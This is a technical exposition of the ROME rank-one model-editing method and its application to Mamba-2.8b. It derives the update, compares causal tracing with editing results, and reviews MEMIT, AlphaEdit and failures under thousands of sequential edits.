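ROME treats a weight matrix W as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is an input vector k, and the value is the output Wk. If the columns of a matrix K are the keys that occur in ordinary text, and the columns of V are the values that should go with them, then W stores these pairs to the extent that WK ≈ V. (In this section, k is a key and no longer the index of a token, and C has nothing to do with the C_i of Mamba's recurrence.)

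A matrix with 5,120 columns can map at most 5,120 linearly independent keys to freely chosen values. Text produces far more keys than that, so an edit that adds one new key-value pair will usually change the values returned for other keys. ROME solves for the edit that changes them least.

### Deriving the update

Let k be the key for "Michael Jordan" and v a value that leads the model to answer "soccer". The new matrix has to return v for k exactly, and its outputs for the keys in K should otherwise change as little as possible:

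minimize ‖(new W − W) K‖² subject to (new W) k = v

The double bars denote the sum of the squares of all entries. Meng and colleagues derive the same update by assuming that W is already the best least-squares fit to K and V. The version above doesn't need this assumption, so it applies to any W that training produces.

The constraint has one equation for each entry of v. Introducing a vector L of Lagrange multipliers, one per equation, and setting the derivative to zero gives

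(new W − W) K Kᵀ = L kᵀ

Now let C = K Kᵀ. This matrix records how often, and how strongly, ordinary keys point in each direction. If C is invertible,

new W = W + L (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Multiplying both sides by k and requiring the result to equal v gives L:

L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The numerator is the difference between the desired output and the current one, and the denominator is a single number. The added matrix is the outer product of two vectors, so it has rank one. In Mamba-2.8b, the two vectors have 7,680 entries in total, and their outer product can change all 13.1 million entries of W_o.

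The formula also gives the effect on any other key k′. Its output changes by

(v − Wk) × (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′ / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk

The edit therefore changes each key's output by v − Wk multiplied by a number, the key's overlap with k. The overlap is 1 for k itself and 0 for a key whose output doesn't change.

### A two-dimensional example

Let W be the identity matrix, so it returns every key unchanged. Suppose ordinary text produces the key (0, 1) four times as often as the key (1, 0), which gives C = diag(1, 4). The new pair is k = (1, 1) and v = (3, 1).

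1. The current output is Wk = (1, 1), so v − Wk = (2, 0).
2. C⁻¹k = (1, 0.25), and (C⁻¹k)ᵀk = 1.25.
3. L = (2, 0) / 1.25 = (1.6, 0).
4. The update L (C⁻¹k)ᵀ is [[1.6, 0.4], [0, 0]], and the new matrix is [[2.6, 0.4], [0, 1]].

The new matrix turns (1, 1) into (3, 1), as required. It changes the output for the rare key (1, 0) by 1.6 and the output for the common key (0, 1) by only 0.4. Other updates would also produce (3, 1), but at a higher total cost:

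| Update | Change for (1, 0), seen once | Change for (0, 1), seen four times | Total squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME: [[1.6, 0.4], [0, 0]] | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.56 + 4 × 0.16 = 3.2 |
| Ignore frequency: [[1, 1], [0, 0]] | 1 | 1 | 1 + 4 × 1 = 5 |
| Spare the common key: [[2, 0], [0, 0]] | 2 | 0 | 4 + 4 × 0 = 4 |

### Choosing the key

Meng and colleagues take k at the last subject token because MLP effects were strongest there in causal tracing. They run the model on texts that end with the subject, record the input to the matrix at the final token, and average the results. Each text begins with a random prefix generated by the model, so the average keeps what the subject contributes in many contexts. They describe the method with 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens but list 20 for GPT-2 XL (ten of 5 tokens and ten of 10). Without prefixes, the overall editing score fell from 89.2 to 86.1 out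 of 100. Using longer prefixes or more of them made almost no difference.

They computed C from 100,000 keys sampled from Wikipedia articles, using every token and not only subject names. The size of the sample doesn't affect the scale of the edit, because multiplying C by a constant leaves the update unchanged. But the sample must contain at least as many linearly independent keys as each key has entries, or C can't be inverted.

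Sen Sharma and colleagues applied ROME to W_a, W_g and W_o in each layer of Mamba-2.8b. They don't state which prefixes or sample size they used to compute keys and refer readers to Meng and colleagues for the details, so the GPT-2 settings are the best available guide. In the README for their code, romba, they describe the edit only as a direct change to one of the block's projection matrices.

The key identifies only the subject, not the fact being asked about. At "Jordan", the model hasn't yet processed "professionally played", so the edited matrix returns the new value whether the rest of the prompt is about Jordan's sport or his birthplace. The edit also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" need separate edits because their subjects, and therefore their keys, are different.

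### Choosing the value

To find v, ROME leaves the weights alone and replaces the matrix's output at the last subject token with a vector that it can adjust. Gradient descent then changes this vector to reduce a loss with two terms:

loss = average of −log P("soccer" | prefix + prompt) + penalty

The average runs over the same random prefixes. The penalty is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the replacement for the prompt "Michael Jordan is a", which measures how much the two probability distributions differ. It penalizes a vector that produces "soccer" by erasing the information that Jordan is a person or an athlete. In GPT-2 XL, the search takes at most 20 steps and stops earlier if the loss falls below 0.05. The whole edit takes about two seconds.

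In the formula of Meng and colleagues, the penalty at this stage covers only the edited subject, although Sen Sharma and colleagues describe the stage as also protecting other subjects. In their example, an edit makes Emmanuel Macron the president of England, and Joe Biden should remain president of the United States. But the weights don't change during the search for v, so a prompt about Biden would give its usual answer regardless of v. Other subjects are at risk only once ROME changes the matrix, and C limits the damage then.

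### Keys and values in a Mamba block

The three projection matrices of a block all accept the update, but their keys and values are different things.

| | W_a | W_g | W_o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | The block's normalized input | The block's normalized input | s ⊗ g |
| Numbers in the key | 2,560 | 2,560 | 5,120 |
| Numbers in the value | 5,120 | 5,120 | 2,560 |
| Where the value goes | Convolution and recurrence | SiLU, then the gate | Residual stream |
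| How it first reaches later tokens | Through the same block | Through higher blocks | Through higher blocks |

For W_o, the value is o, so gradient descent can set the vector added to the residual stream at "Jordan" to any 2,560 numbers, as in a transformer's MLP. Unlike in an MLP, a prefix affects the key through the block's own memory as well as through the residual stream.

W_a and W_g share a key, so both can use the same C in each layer. The equations given earlier leave out a normalization step. In *hanzo-transformers 0.9.2*, a Rust implementation of Mamba, each block rescales its input to a standard size before the projections. The length of the residual stream vector therefore doesn't affect the key, and two subjects have different keys only if their vectors point in different directions.

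For W_g, the value passes through SiLU and becomes the gate, which can only scale s. If s is 0.5 in one channel at "Jordan", an edit that raises the gate from 1 to 5 raises the channel's output from 0.5 to 2.5. If another prefix changes s to 0.1, the same gate gives only 0.5, and if s is −0.5, the output is −2.5, which has the wrong sign. SiLU also never goes below about −0.28, so the gate can't correct the sign by becoming strongly negative. Averaging over prefixes favours gates that work in many contexts, but the edit still depends on s behaving consistently in the channels it uses.

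The value for W_a has a more complicated route to the output. After the convolution and SiLU, it enters the memory and also affects the step size Δ, so an edit that writes "soccer" could also erase some of what came before. Part of the value bypasses the memory. The Rust implementation adds the recurrence's input, multiplied by a parameter D, directly to its output, a term that the simplified equation for s omits. D doesn't depend on the input, according to the documentation of vLLM, software for running language models. Gradient descent can optimize the value through all these steps because each has a derivative, but it has to find a value that produces the right answer despite its side effects.

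### How far does each edit spread?

An edit to W_o or W_g changes the residual stream at "Jordan" but not the memory of its own block, so later words receive the new value only through higher blocks. An edit in a high layer can leave too few blocks above it to carry the value to those words. In the last block, a new value from either matrix at "Jordan" can't affect the answer.

An edit to W_a also affects later tokens within its own block, through both the convolution and the recurrence. Even in block 64, the edit could change what the model reads from memory at "played". But gradient descent may find a value that depends on this direct route and on the number of words between "Jordan" and the end of the prompt. If a rewording lengthens that gap, the convolution might no longer reach the last token, and more of the value would have decayed in memory. The block's equations allow this kind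 of overfitting, but Sen Sharma and colleagues did not test whether it occurs.

An edit can also spread because the changed matrix applies to every token of every text. ROME computes k at the last subject token, but the matrix adds some of the new value wherever a key overlaps with k. An edited W_o could add the value again just after the name. At "professionally", s is read from a memory that contains Jordan's name, so s ⊗ g may resemble the key at "Jordan". For W_a and W_g, the key at "professionally" contains information about Jordan only if lower blocks have written it into that token's residual stream. Adding the value again would probably help with the edited prompt, but it could interfere with other questions about Jordan.

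### Do the keys separate subjects?

None of these differences affects the derivation, which only requires a matrix, an invertible C and a value that produces the new answer. In 2020, before the idea was applied to MLPs, David Bau and colleagues solved the same constrained problem to insert a new pair into a convolutional network, using numerical optimization instead of a formula.

An edit that changes one fact and little else also needs keys that separate the subject from everything else. In the two-dimensional example, the key (1, 0.5) has an overlap of 0.9 with k = (1, 1), so it receives 90 percent of the change, while (1, −4) has an overlap of 0 and receives none. If LeBron James's key were like (1, 0.5), an edit to Jordan's sport would also push the model's answer for James strongly toward soccer.

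C offers limited protection against this. It is computed from all the tokens in ordinary text, and few of those are athletes' names. The edit avoids directions that are common in that text, but two athletes may share a direction that is rare elsewhere. Minimizing the total disturbance can then leave a large error for a few similar subjects.

In the lowest block, the input to W_a and W_g at "Jordan" is just that token's embedding, which is the same for Michael Jordan and for the country. An edit to either matrix therefore changes its output identically in both cases, and averaging over prefixes can't help because the prefixes don't affect the key. Later steps may still treat the two cases differently, since the convolution combines the new value with the words before it. In the same block, W_o's key can differ between the two cases because the s in it already reflects "Michael". The same is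 true of the MLP in GPT-2's first layer, which comes after that layer's attention. In higher blocks, W_a and W_g also receive information about the full name from the blocks below.

One could measure the separation without editing the model, by computing overlaps from the keys and C. For a good matrix, the overlap should stay near 1 when the same subject follows different prefixes, and be near 0 between similar subjects. Sen Sharma and colleagues instead scored the answers of edited models, which tests the key and the value together. A failed edit could therefore mean either that the matrix's keys don't separate the subjects or that no value written at that point reliably produces the new answer.

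## Which matrices and layers accept an edit, and does causal tracing predict them?

Sen Sharma and colleagues used ROME to edit W_a, W_g and W_o in every block of Mamba-2.8b, 192 matrices in all. They scored the edits to each matrix on the first 2,000 records of CounterFact, an editing dataset from Meng and colleagues. For comparison, they ran the same test on the down-projection (the second MLP matrix) in each layer of Pythia-2.8b.

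### What counts as a successful edit?

Each of CounterFact's 21,919 records pairs a factual prompt with a false answer that the model should learn to give. In one example from Meng and colleagues, the edit makes Pierre Curie's area of work medicine instead of physics. A record also contains two paraphrases of the prompt and ten prompts about similar subjects that share the true answer, such as other physicists. These prompts provide three scores:

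- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one on the edited prompt.
- Generalization is the same share on the paraphrases.
- Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects on which their own correct answer is still more probable than the new one.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/efficacy + 1/generalization + 1/specificity)

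Scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6 have a harmonic mean of about 0.79, slightly below their ordinary average of 0.83. The gap is much larger when one score is very low. With perfect efficacy and generalization but a specificity of 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.25, while the ordinary average is 0.70.

Before any edit, GPT-2 XL has an overall score of 30.5. Its efficacy is 22.2 percent because it already prefers the false answer in some records, and its specificity is 78.1 percent because it gets some of the similar subjects wrong. Perfect efficacy and generalization with unchanged specificity would give an overall score of about 91, so ROME's score of 89.2 in GPT-2 XL is close to the practical maximum.

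Efficacy measures only whether the new answer is more probable than the old one. Suppose an edit lowers "basketball" from 0.80 to 0.05 and raises "soccer" from 0.02 to 0.06, while "for" becomes the most probable next word. The edit counts as a success, although the model still wouldn't output "soccer". Meng and colleagues therefore also report the average gap between the two answers' probabilities. For ROME in GPT-2 XL, the new answer leads by 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt and by 62.7 on paraphrases. Knowledge Editor, an older method that trains a second network to predict weight changes, has an efficacy of 84.3 percent but an average lead of only 33.9 points. Sen Sharma and colleagues define their results only by success rates, so a high score in Mamba could reflect either large or small leads.

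The specificity prompts also don't cover the edited subject's other attributes. ROME's key identifies Jordan and not his sport, so editing his sport could also change the birthplace the model gives for him, but CounterFact tests only other athletes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) estimated this kind of damage in GPT-J by having the unedited model continue the phrase "[subject] is a" and measuring how much worse the edited model predicted those continuations. Edits in later layers generally did less damage by this measure but scored worse on the paper's other measures. A sweep that included this measure might therefore favour somewhat later layers in Mamba too.

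### The sweep through Mamba-2.8b

Editing any of the three matrices gives high overall scores across a range of early to middle layers. W_o gives the best results, with better generalization than the other two and competitive specificity. W_g is less dependable, with sudden drops in efficacy and generalization at some middle layers, and on their project page Sen Sharma and colleagues call it unpredictable after layer 30. For both W_g and W_o, generalization and the overall score decline after about layer 43.

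The sudden drops are unlikely to be sampling noise. When Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 2,000 records in GPT-J, the 95 percent margins were at most 1.2 points on any of the three scores. A more likely cause is that a gate can only scale s, so there may be no gate that reliably produces the new answer in blocks where s is small or unstable at the last subject token. The loss at the end of ROME's search for a value would help test this, because it would be high if the search found no gate that works. A low loss would mean that the search found one but the edited matrix fails to reproduce it on the actual prompt.

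In the sweep, edits to W_a do poorly in early layers, but the paper and the project page disagree about how. The paper reports poor generalization, meaning that the new answer depends on the wording of the prompt. The project page reports that W_a can't achieve high specificity there, meaning that the new answer spreads to similar subjects.

The paper's version seems more likely, for two reasons. First, the paper contrasts W_a directly with W_g and W_o, both of which it says generalize well in early layers. Second, the block's equations suggest it. W_a and W_g have the same key, so if early keys failed to separate subjects, edits to W_g should also spread to similar subjects, and neither account mentions this. Unlike W_g's value, W_a's passes through the convolution and the memory, where neighbouring words can alter its effect. CounterFact's paraphrases put unrelated text before the reworded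 prompt, which is a demanding test for such a value. This argument is indirect, and the scores for W_a's early layers would show which account is right.

### Did causal tracing predict these results?

Sen Sharma and colleagues point to several matches between the sweep and their tracing results. For example, edits to W_g and W_o become less effective after layer 43. This agrees with the path-blocking experiment, in which the vector at the last subject token stops mattering above layer 46. Once later tokens no longer read from "Jordan", a new value written there can't help, wherever the model originally stored the fact. Tracing therefore correctly predicts a ceiling for edits at that token, but this is little evidence that the blocks below the ceiling store the fact.

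The researchers also connect the early weakness of W_a with the path-blocking results, in which blocking s did less damage than blocking g or o. However, blocking o also blocks s and g, so this ranking is weak evidence about W_o itself.

Restoring single states suggested a different target, W_g. Of the three states, g had the pattern closest to that of a transformer's MLP, and W_g also resembles an MLP in its wiring. Sen Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this could make W_g the natural place for an edit. Edits to W_o worked better, which they attributed to the stronger causal effect of o. Tracing could have explained either outcome, so it is a weak prediction. With only three matrices to choose from, a random guess would pick the best one a third of the time.

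Another, simpler explanation for the success of W_o is that editing it lets ROME write any vector directly into the residual stream. This advantage exists even if W_o holds none of the fact being edited.

A stricter test would be whether the blocks with the largest tracing effects for each fact are also the best ones to edit for that fact. The Mamba results can't be used for this test, because the tracing used 400 facts from RELATIONS and the edits used CounterFact. Both sets of results are also averages, which could agree even if tracing didn't predict where to edit individual facts. For example, if three facts had broad tracing peaks centred on layers 5, 10 and 15, but edits to all three worked best at layer 10, the average tracing curve would also peak at layer 10, even though the curve for a single fact wouldn't help predict where to edit it.

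### Tracing and editing the same facts

Hase and colleagues made the comparison fact by fact in GPT-J. They tested the model on about a tenth of CounterFact and kept the 652 facts it completed correctly, about a third of that sample. Sen Sharma and colleagues describe no such filter, so they may have edited some facts that Mamba did not complete correctly before the edit.

For each fact, Hase and colleagues restored MLP outputs in windows of five layers and recorded the largest effect at any token. They then used ROME to edit the same fact at nine different layers. Their main measure of success, the rewrite score, is the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieves:

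rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

Layers with large tracing effects did not reliably have high rewrite scores, which suggests that knowing where a fact is stored doesn't help with editing it. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the default layer for ROME in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers.

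Hase and colleagues also used linear regression to predict the rewrite score from the layer, the tracing effect, or both. They reported R², the share of the variation in the score that the regression explains. The table includes some of their further tests.

| Edit and score | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, rewrite score | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
| ROME, score on paraphrases | 0.279 | 0.001 | 0.303 |
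| ROME, score on similar subjects | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| ROME, rewrite score for facts with the most concentrated tracing effects | 0.927 | 0.020 | 0.929 |
| ROME, erasing the true answer | 0.857 | 0.019 | 0.858 |
| Fine-tuning five layers, forcing the true answer from a noisy prompt | 0.634 | 0.100 | 0.666 |

The first row is less decisive than it looks. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, layer 28, so most of the variation probably comes from the failure there. When nearly all edits succeed, tracing has little variation to explain. The paraphrase scores are more informative because the layer accounts for much less of their variation, so another predictor could explain more of it, but tracing adds only 2.4 percentage points.

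The other rows show two further checks. Most facts have tracing effects at many layers, so any edit might happen to change a layer that stores part of the fact. Hase and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers, and the result was almost the same. They also tried editing tasks that resemble tracing more closely. The closest, which they call fact forcing, adds noise to the subject and trains the model to give the true answer despite the noise. Across all tasks and editing methods, tracing improved the prediction of the rewrite score by at most 3.2 percentage points.

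Meng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in GPT-2 XL. They edited at many combinations of token and layer, and found that edits worked best at the last subject token and generalized best around layer 18, within the range that tracing had identified. Both findings can be correct, since Meng and colleagues compared averages rather than individual facts. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped identify the right token, but note that comparing individual facts would be better evidence for this too. In Mamba, Sen Sharma and colleagues varied the matrix and the layer but always edited at the last subject token, so their sweep doesn't test the choice of token.

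Later work also finds that tracing only roughly predicts which layers to edit. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location to layers 16, 12 and 20 for three wordings of the prompt, so a method that edits a single layer would have no clear target. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, the best layers for editing overlapped with the tracing results but didn't match them exactly, and the study chose its layers by measuring edits directly. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared layers chosen by tracing with the last three layers of Gemma3. The two choices differed by less than half a percentage point on each of edit success, generalization and effect on other answers, although tracing did four points better on a finer test of generalization.

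These studies cover only models that use attention, not Mamba. Their findings still make it risky to infer from Mamba's tracing results which block to edit, or from a successful edit which block held the fact.

### How can an edit work where the fact is not stored?

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override a fact that other layers supply. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edited layer can add enough in favour of the new answer to outweigh the old one without removing the old one from its source.

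Suppose ten blocks each raise the score of "basketball" relative to "soccer" by 1, so that "basketball" leads by 10. A matrix in another block contributes nothing to this fact. ROME edits that matrix so that it lowers the lead by 15 at "Jordan". "Soccer" now leads by 5, though the ten blocks still work as before. ROME is likely to produce this kind of result because it chooses a value by tuning it against the output of the whole model.

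Real layers respond to what the layers below have written, as well as adding to the scores. An edit below the ten blocks could therefore also change their input so that they no longer retrieve "basketball". An edit above them has to outweigh what they have already written. In both cases the edit succeeds outside the layers that supplied the original fact.

Hase and colleagues summarize the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," but leave it as a hypothesis. They see a difficulty with it, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, so it should matter where information enters the stream. They cite a 2021 study of BERT by Zhao and colleagues as evidence that swapping layers badly damages a transformer. When Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact, they cited work by Zhao and colleagues from the same year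 for nearly the opposite point, that changing the order of layers makes little difference.

The override account fits the Mamba sweep well. If an edit could succeed only in the matrix that originally held the fact, edits to W_a, W_g and W_o shouldn't all work across many blocks. But the sweep doesn't rule out localized storage, since a fact could be stored in a few blocks while edits to many others override it. To test for this, one could edit a block outside the suspected location and then read the residual stream just above the suspected blocks. If those blocks still add "basketball", the edit has overridden the fact without replacing it.

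Erasing a fact wouldn't show where it is stored either, because erasure only requires lowering the old answer's probability. A distant layer can do that by adding something that counteracts the answer. This may be why causal tracing predicted erasure no better than insertion in GPT-J.

### The missing fine-tuning baseline

Sen Sharma and colleagues don't compare ROME with fine-tuning, which changes the same weights by ordinary gradient descent and doesn't treat the matrix as a memory of keys and values. Without this comparison, a high score in Mamba could mean that ROME is a strong method, that the matrix has a special role, or just that a large model is easy to train to prefer one word.

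Meng and colleagues did include such baselines for transformers. Their plain fine-tuning trains one layer until the new answer becomes probable, and a second version limits how far each weight can move. These are their results for 2,000 records in GPT-J, in percent:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
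| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

The three methods have similar efficacy. Plain fine-tuning spreads the new answer to most similar subjects, while the limited version often fails on paraphrases. Only ROME does well on both similar subjects and paraphrases. If the same were true in Mamba, that would be good evidence that the keys at the last subject token separate subjects, because ROME relies on them to keep the edit to one subject.

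Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, argue that editing studies have often made the fine-tuning baseline look worse than it is. Many of these studies train on one fact until the model has learned it, then move on to the next, so later edits overwrite earlier ones. Standard training goes through the whole set of facts repeatedly. When Yang and colleagues switched one fine-tuning method to the standard order, its success rate in LLaMA-3-8B on ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, rose from 75.3 to 99.7 percent, and from 67.2 to 91.8 percent on reworded questions.

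This correction doesn't overturn the GPT-J results, because ROME makes one edit at a time, and with a single fact the two training orders are the same. Another result from Yang and colleagues is more relevant to the Mamba sweep. They fine-tuned five parts of each layer in three transformers, including 160 locations in LLaMA-3-8B alone. Fine-tuning at nearly every location gave almost perfect success on the edited questions, and they conclude that the capacity to acquire knowledge is widespread in the model. If so, it is unsurprising that all three of Mamba's matrices accept edits, and this is poor evidence that any of them stored the original facts.

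Location mattered more for generalization, which was highest for edits in early layers, around 3 to 8, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. *Moir* (2026), which still uses causal tracing to choose where to edit, places recall in layers 2 to 8 of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. Tracing thus points to about the same region that is best for generalization in this case. But Yang and colleagues prioritized preserving the model's other abilities and chose layer 22, far outside the range that tracing identifies, so the best layer depends partly on which kind of damage one wants to avoid.

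On CounterFact, though, their fine-tuning method generalized poorly to paraphrases. After 3,000 edits in LLaMA-3-8B, it succeeded on 99.7 percent of the edited prompts but only 33.2 percent of the paraphrases. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each edit over several layers, reached 71.9 and 48.5 percent. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap on paraphrases to the unrelated text that CounterFact puts before them. MEMIT accounts for such text by optimizing its edits with added prefixes, and fine-tuning overtook MEMIT when it used prefixes too. In the masked diffusion study, however, MEMIT generalized much better than a limited form of fine-tuning, so a fine-tuning baseline won't always match it.

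For Mamba, a fair baseline would fine-tune each of the 192 matrices on one record at a time, with the same random prefixes that ROME uses, and compare all three scores. This would also help explain the sudden drops in W_g. If fine-tuning failed at the same layers, it would be hard to store a new fact in those gates by any method, but if it succeeded, the problem would be how ROME chooses its keys and values.

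## Do the editing results extend to many edits and to newer Mamba models?

Sen Sharma and colleagues edited one fact at a time, in one model from 2023. Keeping a model up to date would take thousands of edits to the same weights, and newer Mamba models arrange those weights differently. Searches of arXiv found no test of MEMIT, AlphaEdit or repeated editing on any version of Mamba, on RWKV (another recurrent language model), or on hybrids that mix recurrent layers with attention. The measurements below come from transformers, except for one study of hybrids that involves no editing. This section derives their implications for Mamba from its equations.

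### How edits interfere with each other

A ROME edit changes the output for every other key by the difference v − Wk, multiplied by the overlap between that key and the edited one. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, added up these changes over a series of edits. After n edits, the output for an unrelated key k′ has moved by

sum over i of overlap(k_i, k′) × (v_i − W_(i−1) k_i)

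where W_(i−1) is the matrix just before edit i. Each edited fact also suffers interference from every later edit, so the earliest edits are the most exposed.

Repeated editing would be harmless only if all the overlaps were zero. Hu and colleagues computed them for 128 facts from CounterFact in models from several transformer families, including Pythia-2.8b. Most overlaps were close to zero, as was their average, but a few were large. Larger models had smaller overlaps. The researchers conclude that interference grows linearly with the number of edits and call this interference the fundamental reason repeated editing fails.

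Linear growth is the pessimistic case, though. If positive and negative overlaps are equally common and the changes point in unrelated directions, much of the interference cancels. The total then grows with the square root of n, so 1,000 edits would move an output about 32 times as far as one edit.

According to the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), the original ROME failed within 100 successive edits, while a revised version, r-ROME, completed 5,000 on CounterFact without collapsing, although the model's performance on other tasks slowly declined. Both versions store facts in the same kind of matrix, so overlap probably wasn't the only cause of the original's early failure.

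### MEMIT: one solution for many facts

MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues published in 2023, solves for a whole batch of facts at once. Let the columns of K_new be the keys of the facts to edit, and let the columns of V_new be their new values. ROME requires the new value exactly, but MEMIT balances the error on the new facts against the disturbance to ordinary keys:

minimize ‖(new W) K_new − V_new‖² + μ ‖(new W − W) K‖²

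The weight μ sets how much the disturbance counts. With C = K Kᵀ as before, the solution is

new W = W + R K_newᵀ (μC + K_new K_newᵀ)⁻¹

where R = V_new − W K_new, the differences between the desired and current outputs. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEdit*, give the formula with μ = 1. The change has at most as many independent directions as there are facts in the batch.

With a single fact, MEMIT moves the output only a fraction q / (μ + q) of the way to the new value, where q = kᵀC⁻¹k. In the earlier two-dimensional example, q is 1.25 and the first number of the output should rise from 1 to 3. It reaches 2.11 with μ = 1 and 2.85 with μ = 0.1. ROME is the limit as μ goes to zero. Multiplying C by a constant changes the result of MEMIT but not of ROME, so anyone applying MEMIT to Mamba would have to choose μ together with the sample of ordinary text.

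MEMIT also spreads the change over several neighbouring layers. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes the method as dividing the change evenly and working upwards, accounting at each layer for the edits below it. With five layers, the lowest supplies a fifth of the desired change to the residual stream, the next supplies a quarter of what is still missing, and so on.

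This algebra applies to W_o, with s ⊗ g at the last subject token as the key. Because this key identifies only the subject, two new facts about Jordan in the same batch have nearly the same key but different values. The least-squares solution then returns roughly the average of the two values, which may produce neither answer.

### AlphaEdit: using directions that other facts leave free

AlphaEdit restricts each change to directions that ordinary keys hardly use. Fang and colleagues collect keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and compute the eigenvectors of C. The eigenvalue of each one measures how strongly the keys use that direction. They keep only the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.01 and build from them a projection matrix P, which removes every other direction from a vector. If K_old contains the keys of earlier edits, the update is

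new W = W + R K_newᵀ P (K_old K_oldᵀ P + K_new K_newᵀ P + I)⁻¹

If the eigenvalues were exactly zero, the outputs for all the sampled keys would not change. In practice the eigenvalues are rarely zero, so Fang and colleagues use a threshold, which makes the protection approximate. The protection also covers only the sampled keys. ROME, by contrast, needs an invertible C, which has no zero eigenvalues.

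The formula also shows when an edit will have little effect. For a first edit of one fact, the output moves by the fraction ‖Pk‖² / (1 + ‖Pk‖²) of the desired change, where ‖Pk‖² is the squared length of the key's part in the free directions. The edit achieves 90 percent of the change if ‖Pk‖² is 9, but only 20 percent if it is 0.25. A subject whose key lies almost entirely in busy directions is therefore hard to edit, though it is also well protected from other edits.

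### What happens after thousands of edits?

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to the same model, with these results in percent:

| Method | GPT-J, efficacy | GPT-J, specificity | LLaMA3-8B, efficacy | LLaMA3-8B, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 16.2 | 83.1 | 7.9 | 89.5 |
| ROME | 57.5 | 52.1 | 64.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 98.6 | 63.6 | 65.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 75.5 | 98.9 | 67.9 |

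Both scores compare the probabilities of two answers, so a model that produces noise gets about 50 percent on each. ROME's 57.5 percent in GPT-J is therefore close to complete failure, although its efficacy in that model is almost perfect for a single edit.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced AlphaEdit's scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000, in batches of 100. This is the efficacy they measured:

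| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

After 5,000 edits, generalization and specificity were also close to 50 percent in all four models. GPT-J's recovery is hard to explain, since another 5,000 edits should not repair a damaged matrix. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artifact of the evaluation, so the exact point of failure is also uncertain. The damage extended beyond the edited facts, as Llama3-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. The edited models also generated incoherent text, even at the original scale of 2,000 edits, but the researchers could not determine whether the edits or the published code caused this.

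Batch size also matters. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 edits one at a time. In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits, while a single batch of 10,000 still worked. They also proved upper limits on how large the edited matrix can grow. The limit rises linearly with the number of edits if a method ignores earlier edits, and logarithmically if it includes their keys, as AlphaEdit does.

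Their own method keeps the limit constant by reproducing the batch solution at each step. It stores running sums over the edits so far and measures every difference R against the original matrix, not the latest one. After 1,000 and 10,000 edits with MEMIT's objective in Qwen3-8B, the new answer was the top-ranked token for 98.8 and 91.3 percent of edits, respectively. Success on paraphrases was much lower, at 54.4 and 49.0 percent. MMLU accuracy fell only from 72.5 to 70.5 percent. The method matches batch editing exactly only for one layer, or for several layers with independent objectives.

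### What would need checking in Mamba-2.8b?

Most of these methods' requirements concern the keys. Measuring the overlaps between s ⊗ g for different subjects is already a useful check for single edits, and it would also show how much interference to expect from many. The results could be compared with Hu and colleagues' measurements in Pythia-2.8b. Multiplying by g should not be an obstacle, because Llama's MLPs also multiply by a gate just before the matrix that MEMIT edits. But s also depends on the block's memory, so one would have to check that a subject's key stays stable when the preceding text changes.

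AlphaEdit also needs free directions, which are ones that existing keys barely use. Mamba could have many of them, since a channel whose gate is near zero on almost all text leaves its direction nearly unused. But the channel is useful for an edit only if its gate is not near zero at the subject being edited. The eigenvalue threshold of 0.01, below which a direction counts as free, would also need to be reset. If Mamba's keys were ten times smaller than an MLP's, the eigenvalues would be 100 times smaller, so an eigenvalue of 0.5 would drop to 0.005 and its direction would wrongly count as free.

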